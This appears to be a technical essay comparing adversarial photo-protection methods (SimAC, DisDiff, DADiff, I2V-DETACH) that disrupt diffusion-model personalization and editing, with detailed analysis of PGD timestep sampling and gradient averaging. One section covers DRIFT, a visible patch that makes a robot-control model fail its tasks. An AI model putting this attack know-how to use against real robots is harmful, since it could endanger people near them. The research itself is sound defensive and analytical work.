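SimAC also reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of epochs. Its 20 epochs contain 180 PGD steps. If the search runs once per photo, it adds 115 to 250 gradients, for a total of 295 to 430, compared with 450 for the baseline. SimAC saves 60% of the surrogate training, but the feature loss adds work to each PGD step.

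### Does gradient size matter if PGD uses only the sign?

A sign-gradient step ignores the size of each pixel's gradient, which seems to weaken the case for SimAC. The factor √ᾱ_t, which accounts for part of the decline in gradient size, is the same for every pixel, so it does not change the signs.

A small gradient can still spoil the update to a pixel because it may be exactly zero, the computer may round it to zero, or random variation between noise draws may outweigh it.

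Wang and colleagues report gradients that are small "and even zero" at large t, but their count of values below 10⁻¹⁰ doesn't separate true zeros from tiny numbers. Whether a gradient is stored as zero depends partly on the number format. Standard 16-bit floating point has no positive value below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ becomes zero and the pixel doesn't change. In 32-bit floating point, the same gradient keeps its sign and the pixel changes by a full step.

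Even if many gradients are zero, the lost steps may not explain the whole improvement. With a step size of 0.005, a pixel needs 13 steps to reach a limit of 16/255, and if 60% of Anti-DreamBooth's 450 steps did nothing, 180 would remain. Losing steps could still weaken the result, because those after the first 13 help average out noise. A longer baseline run would test this. If the wasted steps are the only problem, Anti-DreamBooth should match 50 epochs of SimAC after about 125.

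Noise is a more plausible problem than rounding, but there is little direct evidence for it. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Make the Most of Everything*, plotted the loss and the gradient size during a PGD run that used one random timestep per step. Both fluctuated widely, whereas the loss rose steadily in a run that combined several timesteps. The fluctuations don't prove that the signs were unreliable, because the loss differs between timesteps even when the photo stays the same. A more direct test would compute the gradient twice at the same t, with different noise, and count how many signs agree. If agreement fell towards 50% at large t, those steps would be close to random.

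A better argument for SimAC than wasted steps comes from the linear estimate used for classifiers. Under this estimate, a small step raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the slopes' absolute values, which is the score that the greedy search uses. The timestep with the highest score is therefore the one whose loss will rise most, even though a step at any timestep moves the pixels equally far.

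Choosing timesteps with strong gradients also helps raise the average loss over all timesteps, which fine-tuning tries to reduce. Suppose the loss has a slope of +5 with respect to a pixel at t = 50, but −0.1 at both t = 500 and t = 900. Increasing the pixel value raises the average loss, but a sign-gradient method that draws one of these timesteps at random moves the pixel the wrong way two times out of three. The weak gradients do harm here even though they are neither zero nor noisy. How often this happens depends on how much gradient signs differ across timesteps, which SimAC's measurements of gradient size don't show.

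### The re-test with other versions of Stable Diffusion

Tang and colleagues later compared SimAC with Anti-DreamBooth while testing their own method, DADiff, which sums gradients over 25 timesteps. They used 16 people each from VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, a radius of 0.05 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the training prompt, SimAC did worse than Anti-DreamBooth on VGGFace2, with an FDFR of 72% against 78%, but better on CelebA-HQ, with 97% against 77%.

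The same split appears across their five prompts, with SimAC scoring the higher FDFR on all five for CelebA-HQ but on only one for VGGFace2. SimAC had doubled FDFR on VGGFace2 for the mirror prompt in its original test, but here it scored 25% against Anti-DreamBooth's 30%. With 16 people per dataset, a gap of five or six points could easily be due to chance, but the loss of a 45-point lead probably isn't.

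The Stable Diffusion version seems to be an important difference. Tang and colleagues also built perturbations on three versions and tested each set on all three. Each cell in the table gives the FDFR for SimAC, followed by the FDFR for Anti-DreamBooth.

| Perturbation built on | Tested on 1.4 | Tested on 1.5 | Tested on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 29% / 48% | 19% / 50% | 59% / 16% |
| Version 1.5 | 4% / 39% | 26% / 37% | 79% / 9% |
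| Version 2.1 | 24% / 25% | 44% / 10% | 70% / 16% |

SimAC loses in all four combinations of versions 1.4 and 1.5. Of the five combinations that involve version 2.1, it wins four and nearly ties the fifth. SimAC's own experiments mostly used version 2.1. The frequency explanation should apply to all three versions, so it can't account for this reversal by itself.

Tang and colleagues describe the table's values as averages over both datasets and five prompts, but their separate results for version 1.5 average 55% for SimAC and 49% for Anti-DreamBooth, not the table's 26% and 37%. The VGGFace2 results alone are closer, averaging 32% and 36%. Anti-DreamBooth's 16% on version 2.1 is also far below the 43% to 87% that Wang and colleagues measured on individual prompts. Differences in how the two groups ran the same baseline may be as large as the differences between the methods. SimAC will probably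 help on version 2.1, but dropping large timesteps may not always improve protection.

### DisDiff: smaller steps at large t

Instead of discarding weak timesteps, a method can take smaller steps there. Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Disrupting Diffusion*, do this in a method called DisDiff. They multiply the step size by

h(t) = ½ · (cos(πt/T) + 1)

where T is the largest timestep. The multiplier is 0.98 at t = 100, 0.5 at t = 500 and 0.02 at t = 900, so a step at t = 900 moves each pixel value only about a fortieth as far as one at t = 100. This restores some of the information about size that the sign removes. It needs no search and no additional gradients, but the curve is the same for every photo.

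To justify the curve, Liu and colleagues score each timestep by the size of its gradient minus the gradient's entropy, after scaling both from 0 to 1. Low entropy means the gradient is concentrated in a few places, ideally on the face. As t grows, the score falls and the model's attention shifts from the face to irrelevant parts of the image.

The entropy may add little independent evidence. Liu and colleagues compute it by passing the gradient through a softmax, which turns the values into positive shares that sum to 1. When all the values are close to zero, the shares are almost equal, and the entropy falls below its maximum by about half the variance of the gradient. With gradients as small as those in the SimAC measurements, the entropy would therefore mostly measure gradient size again.

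DisDiff also adds a loss on the network's attention maps, which record how strongly each word in the prompt influences each part of the image. This loss weakens the link between the made-up word and the person's face. With both changes, FDFR on VGGFace2 at a radius of 0.05 rose from 62% to 77% on the training prompt and from 72% to 95% on the portrait prompt. On CelebA-HQ, at a radius of 0.07, it rose by only six or seven points.

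Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately, which the SimAC experiments did not do. Each change raised FDFR and lowered ISM compared with Anti-DreamBooth, which is better evidence than SimAC's that timesteps should be treated unequally. They also tried a logarithmic curve and ᾱ_t itself as multipliers, but kept the cosine because it gave the lowest ISM.

Tang and colleagues compared DisDiff with SimAC, which Liu and colleagues didn't do. DisDiff had a higher FDFR than Anti-DreamBooth on all five prompts for both datasets, and it matched or beat SimAC on all but the portrait prompt for VGGFace2. The attention loss may explain part of that lead.

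DisDiff's advantage is large enough to make a smaller radius worth considering. On VGGFace2, it reached an FDFR of 59% at a radius of 0.03, close to Anti-DreamBooth's 62% at 0.05, although the faces still detected looked slightly more like the real person. If both perturbations use the same fraction of their allowed radius, the one at 0.03 has a PSNR about 4.4 dB higher.

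## DADiff: averaging gradients over 25 timesteps

SimAC and DisDiff treat timesteps unequally, but each of their PGD steps still uses the gradient from a single timestep. In DADiff, Tang and colleagues compute gradients at 25 timesteps for every step and follow their sum. They agree that some timesteps matter more than others, but argue that all of them carry useful information. The sum is 25 times the average, so both have the same signs and give the same sign-gradient step.

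### How one step works

DADiff keeps Anti-DreamBooth's alternation between surrogate training and perturbation, with 50 rounds of six PGD steps, or 300 steps in total. One PGD step runs as follows:

1. Split the 1,000 timesteps into 25 segments of 40 (0 to 39, 40 to 79 and so on) and draw one timestep at random from each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at each of the 25 timesteps.
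3. Add up the 25 gradients.
4. Divide the sum by its L1 norm, which is the total of its absolute values.
5. Move each pixel value by 0.005 in the direction of the sign, then clip the change to the radius of 0.05.

As in Anti-DreamBooth, the step size is a tenth of the radius, which is 6.4/255 if the pixel values run from −1 to 1.

The segments ensure that every step covers the whole range of noise levels. If the 25 timesteps were drawn independently from the full range, any particular segment would go unsampled 36% of the time (0.96²⁵). Missing the segment with the strongest gradients would change the sum substantially.

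Line 4 matters because DADiff combines two losses; with a single loss, it wouldn't change any sign. One is the ordinary noise-prediction loss. The other acts on the network's attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other (self-attention) and to the words of the prompt (cross-attention). This attention loss pushes the self-attention outputs away from those of the clean photo and pulls the cross-attention outputs towards those that the clean photo produces with a deliberately harmful prompt. Its gradients are larger, so Tang and colleagues scale each summed gradient to an L1 norm of 1 before adding them, with weights of 1 and 0.4.

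The harmful prompt comes from an earlier stage, in which Tang and colleagues start with the numerical encoding of "a photo of sks person" and change it over 500 steps to raise the noise-prediction loss. They don't limit the change, because nobody will look at the encoding. Each step uses one timestep, and they normalise the gradient to even out differences in gradient size between timesteps. For the photo, they normalise only after summing the gradients, so those differences remain.

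### One timestep against 25

To test the averaging, Tang and colleagues kept all the losses but used one random timestep at each step instead of 25. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five prompts and 32 people from VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ.

| Measure on the generated images | One timestep per step | 25 timesteps per step |
|---|---|---|
| FDFR (higher means better protection) | 0.32 | 0.93 |
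| ISM (lower means better protection) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| BRISQUE (higher means worse images) | 25.0 | 40.6 |
| FID (higher means less like the real photos) | 372.65 | 464.56 |

The change here is 61 percentage points at the same radius, much larger than the 13-point rise in FDFR on VGGFace2 from doubling Anti-DreamBooth's default radius.

The loss rises more steadily with 25 timesteps partly because a total over evenly spread timesteps fluctuates less than the loss at one random timestep.

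The attention losses complicate the result. Anti-DreamBooth uses the ordinary loss with one timestep per step, so it can fill the remaining cell in a comparison of the two changes:

| Loss | FDFR, one timestep | FDFR, 25 timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 0.37 (Anti-DreamBooth) | 0.59 |
| Ordinary and attention losses | 0.32 | 0.93 |

The attention losses don't help with one timestep, but they add 34 points with 25. Averaging seems to matter most for this combination of losses; with the ordinary loss, it adds only 22 points. Even that may overstate the gain, which would be ten points if measured against the 0.49 that Anti-DreamBooth averages in the separate results for each dataset and prompt.

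DADiff's lead over other methods is mostly on prompts that weren't used to build the perturbation. On the training prompt, DisDiff already reached an FDFR of 0.97 on VGGFace2 and 0.98 on CelebA-HQ, leaving almost no room for improvement. On the unseen prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person", DADiff reached 0.91 and 0.88, while the best scores among the other methods were 0.22 and 0.56.

DADiff's lead shrinks when the user's training differs more from what the owner expected. When the user trained DreamBooth with "asdf" as the made-up word instead of "sks", DADiff's FDFR on the portrait prompt was 0.25. Against LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, it was 0.31, just above DisDiff's 0.28.

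### The sign of a sum and a vote of signs

DADiff adds the gradients from several timesteps and takes the sign of the sum. Another method could take the sign at each timestep and use the most common sign for each pixel, or rescale the gradients to the same size before adding them. These rules can give different signs for the same pixel. The table shows two invented pixels over five timesteps. The scaled columns divide each slope by the average size of all the slopes in the image at that timestep.

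| Timestep | Average slope size | Pixel A | Pixel A, scaled | Pixel B | Pixel B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | +6 | +0.75 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 300 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 500 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 700 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.25 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| 900 | 0.1 | +0.1 | +1 | +0.08 | +0.8 |
| Sum | | +2.6 | −1.5 | −0.62 | +1.9 |

Both pixels have two positive slopes and three negative ones, so a majority vote would lower both. DADiff uses the sign of the unscaled sum, which raises pixel A and lowers pixel B. Scaling before summing would lower pixel A and raise pixel B.

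For pixel A, the gradient at t = 100 outweighs the other four combined. Low-noise gradients probably dominate in DADiff too, since Tang and colleagues confirm that gradients shrink as t grows. If the typical gradient shrank by a fifth from each segment to the next, the five segments with the least noise would contribute about two-thirds of the total gradient size. DADiff may therefore resemble SimAC more than its even coverage suggests, because the timesteps that SimAC would choose have most of the influence.

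Voting on gradient signs has been studied as a way to reduce communication when many computers train one network. In *signSGD* (2018), each computer sends only the signs of its gradient, and the majority sign determines each update. *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) states that voting works when each computer's signs are right more than half the time. Noise that is symmetric around the true gradient, with a single peak, meets that condition.

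Timesteps may not meet this condition. Raising the total loss over pixel A's five timesteps requires moving up, but a timestep picked at random gives a down vote 60% of the time. Taking more votes makes the mistake more likely, and a majority of 25 random votes would be down about 85% of the time.

When PGD uses one timestep per step, each timestep's gradient counts equally regardless of its size, so over many steps a pixel drifts in the direction in which most of the gradients point. Taking more steps doesn't make this direction match the sign of the summed gradients. Keeping a running total of unscaled gradients across steps would come closer to DADiff's rule without computing extra gradients, though the older gradients would come from earlier versions of the photo.

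### An idealised calculation

Averaging also reduces random error. The following calculation isolates that effect by assuming that the draws are independent estimates of the same gradient, with normally distributed noise. Suppose a pixel's average slope is 0.2 times the standard deviation of a single draw.

One draw then has the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 25 draws divides the standard deviation by √25 = 5. The average slope then equals one standard deviation, and the sign is wrong 16% of the time. A majority vote of the same 25 draws would be wrong about 21% of the time, because it ignores how large each slope is.

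These rates don't depend heavily on the normal distribution. A lemma from *signSGD*, which *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) restates, covers any symmetric noise with a single peak. If S is the average slope divided by the standard deviation,

probability of a wrong sign ≤ 1/2 − S / (2√3), for S up to 2/√3

At S = 0.2 the limit is 44%, and at S = 1 it is 21%.

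The next step is to work out where the pixel ends up. With DADiff's step size of ε/10, the pixel moves along a line of 21 positions from −ε to +ε. Clipping keeps it in place when it tries to go past either end. If p is the probability of a correct step and q that of a wrong one, each position further from the correct limit becomes less likely by a factor of q/p. In a long run, the pixel's average distance from that limit is therefore approximately

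(ε/10) · q / (p − q)

| | One draw per step | Average of 25 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signs | 42% | 16% |
| Average distance from the correct limit | 0.26ε | 0.02ε |
| Share of the radius used | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| PSNR at a radius of 6.4/255 | 34.0 dB | 32.2 dB |

Averaging leaves the pixel much closer to the limit. This raises the gain in loss by about a third, according to the linear estimate used for classifiers. It also lowers the PSNR by 1.8 dB if every pixel behaves this way, so the perturbation is stronger and easier to see at the same radius.

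Averaging is still better than enlarging the radius, because getting the same extra gain from single draws would take a radius a third larger, which would lower the PSNR by 2.4 dB.

The ratio of slope to standard deviation varies between real pixels. If a slope is twice its standard deviation, a single draw gives the right sign 98% of the time, so averaging can correct almost nothing. If it is a hundredth of its standard deviation, the sign is still close to random after 25 draws. Unequal gradient sizes also reduce the benefit of averaging. In the example where slopes shrink by a fifth per segment, the sum would reduce noise only about as well as nine equal draws, and the wrong-sign rate would be 28% instead of 16%.

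### Whether stronger perturbations are more visible

Tang and colleagues measure only the generated images, so they don't show whether averaging made the protected photos look worse. Averaging could lower their PSNR by at most 2.5 dB, because Anti-DreamBooth already used 0.75 of its radius at the default setting and the perturbation can't exceed the full radius.

In other comparisons at a fixed radius, more visible perturbations often protect better, but not always. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, the strongest of ten methods on faces is also the most visible. This method is the paper's own network, which learns from a loss averaged over timesteps and noise. Its PSNR is 33.6 dB, against 34.6 to 35.6 dB for the other nine. The radius is probably 6/255, in which case the network uses 0.89 of it and the others use between 0.71 and 0.80. Among the other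 nine, MetaCloak is the most visible but protects less well than four of them.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, found the opposite pattern when they compared seven defences against editing, all at 8/255. Their own method disrupted the most edits on Stable Diffusion 3 (90%) and had the highest PSNR (35.4 dB). PhotoGuard's encoder attack disrupted 58%, with a PSNR of 31.7 dB.

SPIN averages over several noise draws, so averaging doesn't always produce a visible perturbation. It starts at zero and takes only 20 steps of 1/255. Its PSNR implies a share of the radius of 0.54, about what 20 steps in random directions would give. Many of its signs probably kept changing between steps, though together the steps were effective. Evidently, a small perturbation from a better loss can be more effective than a large one from a worse loss.

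### Twenty-five times the gradients

DADiff's 300 steps use 7,500 timestep evaluations per photo, while the single-timestep version uses 300. The ablation therefore changes both how the method combines gradients and how many it computes. Tang and colleagues don't report a single-timestep run with 7,500 steps, or results for any number of segments other than 25.

Averaging gradients over 25 timesteps adds considerably to the computation. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* lists 92 seconds per photo for Anti-DreamBooth on an RTX 5090 GPU, including surrogate training. If PGD steps take half of that time, computing 25 times as many gradients would take about 19 minutes, not counting the attention losses.

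The idealised pixel shows why the comparison needs equal computation. Single draws also average out over time, provided the steps are small enough:

| Gradients in total | Draws per step | Steps | Step size | Average distance from the correct limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ε/10 | 0.26ε |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ε/20 | about 0.14ε |
| 300 | 25 | 12 | ε/10 | 0.21ε |
| 7,500 | 25 | 300 | ε/10 | 0.02ε |
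| 7,500 | 1 | 7,500 | ε/250 | 0.01ε |

With 300 gradients, halving the step size helps more than averaging, because averaging 25 gradients per step leaves only 12 steps. With 7,500 gradients, tiny steps that each use a single draw do slightly better than DADiff's settings. Running 7,500 single-draw steps at ε/10 would not help, because the pixel would still end up 0.26ε short on average.

Optimisation theory points the same way for ordinary gradient steps, which keep the gradient's size. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) quotes a standard result for smooth convex problems, where the error after T steps is of the order of

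1/T + σ/√T

with σ the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Averaging m draws replaces σ with σ/√m, so the second term becomes σ/√(mT). That term depends only on the total number of draws, mT. For a fixed total, more draws per step means fewer steps, so the first term grows. The loss of a diffusion model isn't convex and PGD uses signs, so this is only a guide.

### Tests with equal computation

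Only one of the studies considered here matches the number of gradients, and it concerns image classifiers that randomly transform their inputs as a defence. In that field, averaging gradients over the random transformations is called "expectation over transformation". Gradients also differ between draws there, but because of a random rotation or resize instead of a random timestep.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, measured an attack's computation as its number of steps times its random draws per step. They tested a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle between -90 and 90 degrees. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, ten steps with five draws each fooled the classifier on every image, and so did 50 steps with one draw each. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, both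 versions succeeded on 99.0% of images.

Those results are so close to 100% that they could hide a real difference. Gao and colleagues therefore also reran published attacks on five other defences, using one draw per step. The original attacks, which averaged over 10 to 1,000 draws, all had success rates of 100%.

| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Gradients without averaging | Success without averaging |
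|---|---|---|---|
| Guo et al. | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie et al. | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon et al. | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao et al. | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth et al. | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Single draws nearly matched averaging in all five cases, usually with far fewer gradients. In three of them, Gao and colleagues also reduced the step size, as the idealised calculation suggests. They conclude that ordinary PGD already contains "an implicit expectation across iterations". But averaging did slightly better in the one case where both methods used equal computation, and they found that it helps once a defence is random enough.

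In *Divergent Response in Filtered Transformations for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2025), averaging over 20 draws per step instead of 5 lowered the defended classifier's accuracy by 5.8 points at a radius of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. The number of steps stayed the same, so the stronger attack also used four times as many gradients. Still, the larger effect at larger radii makes sense, because a wrong sign weakens the attack more when each pixel can move further.

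The closest test on diffusion models is in *SPIN*, which varies the number of noise draws at one early stage of editing. From a shared starting point, the method generates several noisy continuations and predicts the finished edit from each in one step. It then changes the photo so that the average prediction differs as much as possible from the edit of the clean photo. The table gives the PSNR between edits of protected and clean photos for instructions the owner hadn't used, where lower values mean more disruption.

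| Draws per step | Stable Diffusion 3 | InstructPix2Pix | Seconds per image, Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.57 dB | 15.51 dB | 10.5 |
| 2 | 14.01 dB | 14.36 dB | 12.7 |
| 4 | 13.95 dB | 14.13 dB | 16.0 |
| 8 | 13.96 dB | 14.53 dB | 27.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the second draw, and draws after the fourth add nothing. Gu and colleagues ran every version for 20 steps, so they didn't equalise computation either.

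The comparison is also unusually favourable to averaging, because Gu and colleagues draw the noise once and reuse it at every step. The single-draw version therefore cannot average over time. Even so, the gain from averaging was small compared with what one draw achieved. On the original instructions for Stable Diffusion 3, random perturbations gave 20.8 dB, one draw 11.95 dB and four draws 11.2 dB.

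This makes it less likely that noise reduction alone explains DADiff's 61 points. The gain could also come from covering several timesteps at every step, or from giving large gradients more weight than a vote would. A run with 7,500 single-timestep steps of 0.0002 would help separate these explanations. If it matched DADiff, the benefit would come from computation and smaller steps. If it still fell well short, the more likely reason would be how DADiff combines its gradients.

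### Spreading the loss over timesteps or prompts

*DiffAttack*, the attack on classifiers that clean their inputs with a diffusion model, offers evidence for covering a wide range of timesteps. It adds to the usual classification loss a second loss that pushes the image being denoised away from the noisy image at the same timestep. One experiment applied this second loss to only a third of the timesteps, which were either spread evenly over the whole range, the lowest third, or the highest third. The even spread lowered the classifier's accuracy most.

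All three versions used the same number of timesteps, so computation doesn't explain the difference between them. According to the paper, a loss at small t has usable gradients but doesn't guide the other stages, while a loss at large t guides more of the process but its gradient has to travel a longer path. The path is longer because the gradient passes through a chain of denoising steps. DADiff computes each timestep separately, so the result may not fully apply to it. The comparison also tested where to place many timesteps, not whether many are better than one.

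The choice of timesteps may matter less for other losses. Lee et al. (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, build one perturbation that protects many photos. They compared three sets of five timesteps (2 to 10, 5 to 25 and 30 to 50) and found similar protection with each. If the timesteps are numbered from 1 to 1,000, all three sets lie in the low-noise stage and the test covers only a small part of the range.

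*PhaseBreak* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026), a defence against image-to-video models, defines its loss as an average over network layers and timesteps, but its experiments use only one layer and one timestep, t = 800, with the same noise at every step. The gradient therefore has no random variation to average out, so the results don't add support for averaging. With 250 steps at 16/255, this still made the generated motion much less regular. A measure of sudden changes in speed rose by 59% on Stable Video Diffusion and by 635% on DynamiCrafter, compared with videos made from clean photos.

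Averaging over prompts addresses a similar problem to averaging over timesteps, because the photo's owner doesn't know which edit someone will request. In *NullEdit*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make an editor return the photo almost unchanged, whatever the instruction. Like Tang and colleagues, they average the unscaled gradients before taking the sign. They reason that this keeps the changes that help against many prompts and weakens those that help against only one.

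They built perturbations with one, two, four or eight prompts and tested them on four other prompts, such as adding a hat or a city street. With the radius fixed at 16/255, going from one prompt to eight lowered the instruction-following score from −0.758 to −1.350, where lower means better protection. The results also stayed closer to the original photo. Enlarging the radius from 4/255 to 24/255 lowered the score from −0.450 to −1.346, but it also cut the PSNR of the protected photo from 39.0 to 24.6 dB. Using more prompts therefore lowered the score about two-thirds as much as the sixfold increase in radius.

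Eight prompts also require eight times as many gradients per step, so the same confound applies. It is probably less serious here, because the owner could not learn how the editor responds to "beach" from any number of extra steps on "smiling". The owner could test this by using the eight prompts in turn, one per step, to cover the same instructions with an eighth of the gradients.

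## Cases in which fewer timesteps worked better

Covering more timesteps doesn't always strengthen protection. DADiff protected photos much better with 25 timesteps per PGD step than with one. But I2V-DETACH, which protects photos from being animated by image-to-video models, uses only the noisiest tenth of the denoising process, and its protection weakened when Lee and colleagues widened that range.

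### Detaching the video from the photo

An image-to-video model generates the frames of a clip together, and the photo guides it at every denoising step. Much of this guidance passes through attention layers, which split the photo and the frames into small units called tokens. Each token has a query and a key, each a list of d numbers. The score q · k / √d determines how much the token with query q takes from the token with key k.

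I2V-DETACH lowers a loss with two parts:

L = (average score of video queries with photo keys) − (average score of video queries with video keys)

Lowering the first part weakens the link from the photo to the video, and raising the second makes the frames depend more on one another. The aim is a video that may look good but no longer shows the person or object in the photo. On CogVideoX, the share of the video tokens' attention that went to the photo fell from 0.087 to 0.015.

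The loss requires video frames, so at each iteration I2V-DETACH encodes an altered copy of the photo, repeats it for every frame and adds noise for one randomly drawn timestep. The network then runs once, and each pixel value of the protected photo changes by 1/255. The altered copy moves a little further from the photo with each iteration. Fifty iterations take about ten minutes and 62 GB of memory on an A100.

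### Three radii

Lee and colleagues tested three radii on CogVideoX with 100 pairs of photos and prompts. The similarity score below uses features from the vision network DINO to compare the photo with each generated frame, and a lower score means better protection.

| Radius | Lowest PSNR the radius allows | Similarity to the photo | Drop from the unprotected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 89.2 | – |
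| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 77.7 | 11.5 |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 65.5 | 23.6 |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 61.6 | 27.5 |

Increasing the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 doubles the drop, but a further increase to 16/255 adds only four points. The number of iterations may partly explain this. If the 16/255 run also used 50 steps of 1/255, a pixel whose gradient signs were random would typically end up only about 7/255 from its original value, leaving much of the larger radius unused. At 8/255, the published PSNR of 33.5 dB implies a root-mean-square change of 0.67 times the radius.

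The choice of loss affects the result at least as much as the radius in this comparison. At a radius of 4/255, I2V-DETACH had a slightly lower similarity score (77.7) than the best of four other methods had at 8/255 (78.4).

### Widening the range of timesteps

The default version draws one timestep per iteration, uniformly from the first 10% of denoising, and gives the score of 65.5 above. Protection declined as Lee and colleagues widened this range. They argue that the early stage matters most because the coarse structure of the video forms then, under strong guidance from the photo.

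The ablation doesn't show whether the later timesteps weaken the protection or merely waste iterations. If the range covered the whole process, only about five of the 50 iterations would fall in the first 10%. A pixel needs eight steps of 1/255 to reach the limit, so five useful steps would leave the perturbation weak even if the other 45 did nothing. A fairer test would keep 50 iterations in the early stage and add later ones. If protection still fell, the later timesteps would be weakening it.

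Updates from later timesteps could undo earlier ones. I2V-DETACH never adds gradients from different timesteps before taking the sign, but a pixel that moves up by 1/255 in one iteration and down by the same amount in the next ends up where it started.

### Opposed gradients in a robot-control model

Tae and Lee measured this kind of conflict directly, though not on photos. Their method, DRIFT, makes a robot fail its tasks by placing a patch in view of its wrist camera. The robot's model, π₀, turns random noise into a short series of movements over ten denoising steps. The patch is plainly visible and covers about 2% of the camera image. Its pixels can take any valid value in the main test, so there is no small L-infinity limit. The optimisation still uses sign-gradient steps, so the gradient analysis is relevant here.

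At each denoising step, the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the current noisy movements. DRIFT raises the squared difference between the velocities with and without the patch. The loss can use one denoising step or sum over several. The table gives the share of otherwise successful tasks that failed, averaged over four groups of tasks and three runs.

| Denoising steps in the loss | Task failure |
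|---|---|
| First only | 99.8% |
| First three | 77.5% |
| First five | 79.7% |

The results for three and five steps vary a lot between runs. In one group of tasks, the three-step patch had an average failure rate of 59.4% with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, so the small difference between three and five steps is weak evidence that either is better. The gap between either of them and the single-step patch is much less likely to be noise.

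Effort wasted on ineffective steps can't easily explain this gap. Tae and Lee also built patches for each denoising step separately. A patch built for any one of the first six steps made nearly every task fail, while a patch built for any of the last four had almost no effect. The three-step and five-step losses therefore contain only steps that work well alone.

Tae and Lee compared the directions of the steps' gradients to see how the steps interact. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The first step's gradient was well aligned with those of its neighbours, but its cosine with the last step's gradient was about −0.35.

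They also measured how much gradient length survives addition:

surviving share = ‖g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M‖ / (‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖ + … + ‖g_M‖)

This share is 1 for a single step. It falls to 0.94 for three steps, 0.88 for five and 0.45 for all ten.

### Cancellation before the sign

Two invented gradients for four pixels show how the conflict affects a sign-gradient step:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
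|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-step gradient | +4 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Last-step gradient | −4 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Move | none | up | down | none |

Both gradients have length 5, and their cosine is −9/25 = −0.36, close to the measured value. Their sum has length about 5.7 out of a possible 10, so the surviving share is 0.57.

Following the signs of the first-step gradient, with moves of one unit, would raise the first-step loss by 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9. Following the signs of the summed gradients raises it by only 4, because pixels A and D do not change. If the last-step gradient were twice as long, the sum would be −4, +6, −6, −1. Pixels A and D would then move in the direction that lowers the first-step loss, which would fall by 1 overall.

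The summed gradient is still the right one for raising the total loss. But when the first step's influence on the finished output is larger than its share of the total loss, averaging over timesteps can raise that loss and still produce a weaker perturbation.

The surviving share is only an indirect measure of this problem. PGD ignores the gradient's length, so cancellation matters only where it changes a pixel's sign or makes the gradient zero. The share can also be low when the gradients don't oppose one another. Ten gradients of equal length at right angles to one another would have a share of 1/√10, or about 0.32. The measured share of 0.45 is higher, which implies an average cosine between pairs of about +0.11 if the lengths are equal. Most pairs are probably nearly unrelated or weakly aligned, even though the first and last steps conflict.

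The three-step result is more puzzling. With equal lengths, a share of 0.94 implies strong agreement, with an average cosine of about 0.83, yet adding the second and third steps lowered task failure by 22 points. Either the conflict was much worse at some iterations than on average, or something else also weakened the patch.

### Removing the conflict

Tae and Lee tested their explanation with PCGrad, a technique from multi-task learning. When two gradients have negative cosine similarity, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds the results.

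| Denoising steps in the loss | Surviving share, before and after PCGrad | Task failure, before and after PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.94, 0.99 | 92%, 100% |
| First five | 0.88, 0.97 | 77%, 100% |
| All ten | 0.45, 0.74 | 14.9%, 30.9% |

This is the best evidence that conflict causes at least part of the loss, because the denoising steps stay the same and only the way of combining their gradients changes. But the plain three-step sum did much better here than in the main test (92% against 77.5%), so part of the three-step improvement could be ordinary variation between runs.

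With all ten steps, PCGrad recovers only a small part of the lost strength. Tae and Lee attribute the remaining loss to gradient conflict too severe for PCGrad to remove. The last four steps are also ineffective on their own, so including them may weaken the patch even where their gradients don't oppose the others.

A higher surviving share doesn't guarantee better signs, either. In the four-pixel example, PCGrad would make the sum 36% longer without changing its direction, so every pixel would move as before. With more gradients, or gradients of unequal length, PCGrad can change the signs. Counting those changes would show more directly how PCGrad restored the attack.

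### Errors that carry forward

The order of the denoising steps gives the first one another advantage. The robot's model updates its movements, A, using the camera image and other inputs, o:

A_(k+1) = A_k + v(A_k, o) / 10

Suppose the patch is present at one step only and leaves an error, e_k, in the movements. With a clean camera image from then on, the error develops as

e_(k+1) = e_k + [v(A_k + e_k, o) − v(A_k, o)] / 10

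The model continues from the wrong movements, so its later velocities can be wrong too. The error may shrink or grow, depending on the network.

When Tae and Lee injected the patch at an early step, the deviation in velocity first shrank and then grew again about threefold, although the camera image was clean at every later step. The immediate deviation was largest when they injected the patch at the third or fourth step, but errors from later injections didn't grow more strongly. The first step also takes the least computation to attack, because the optimiser doesn't have to run any earlier steps to reach it.

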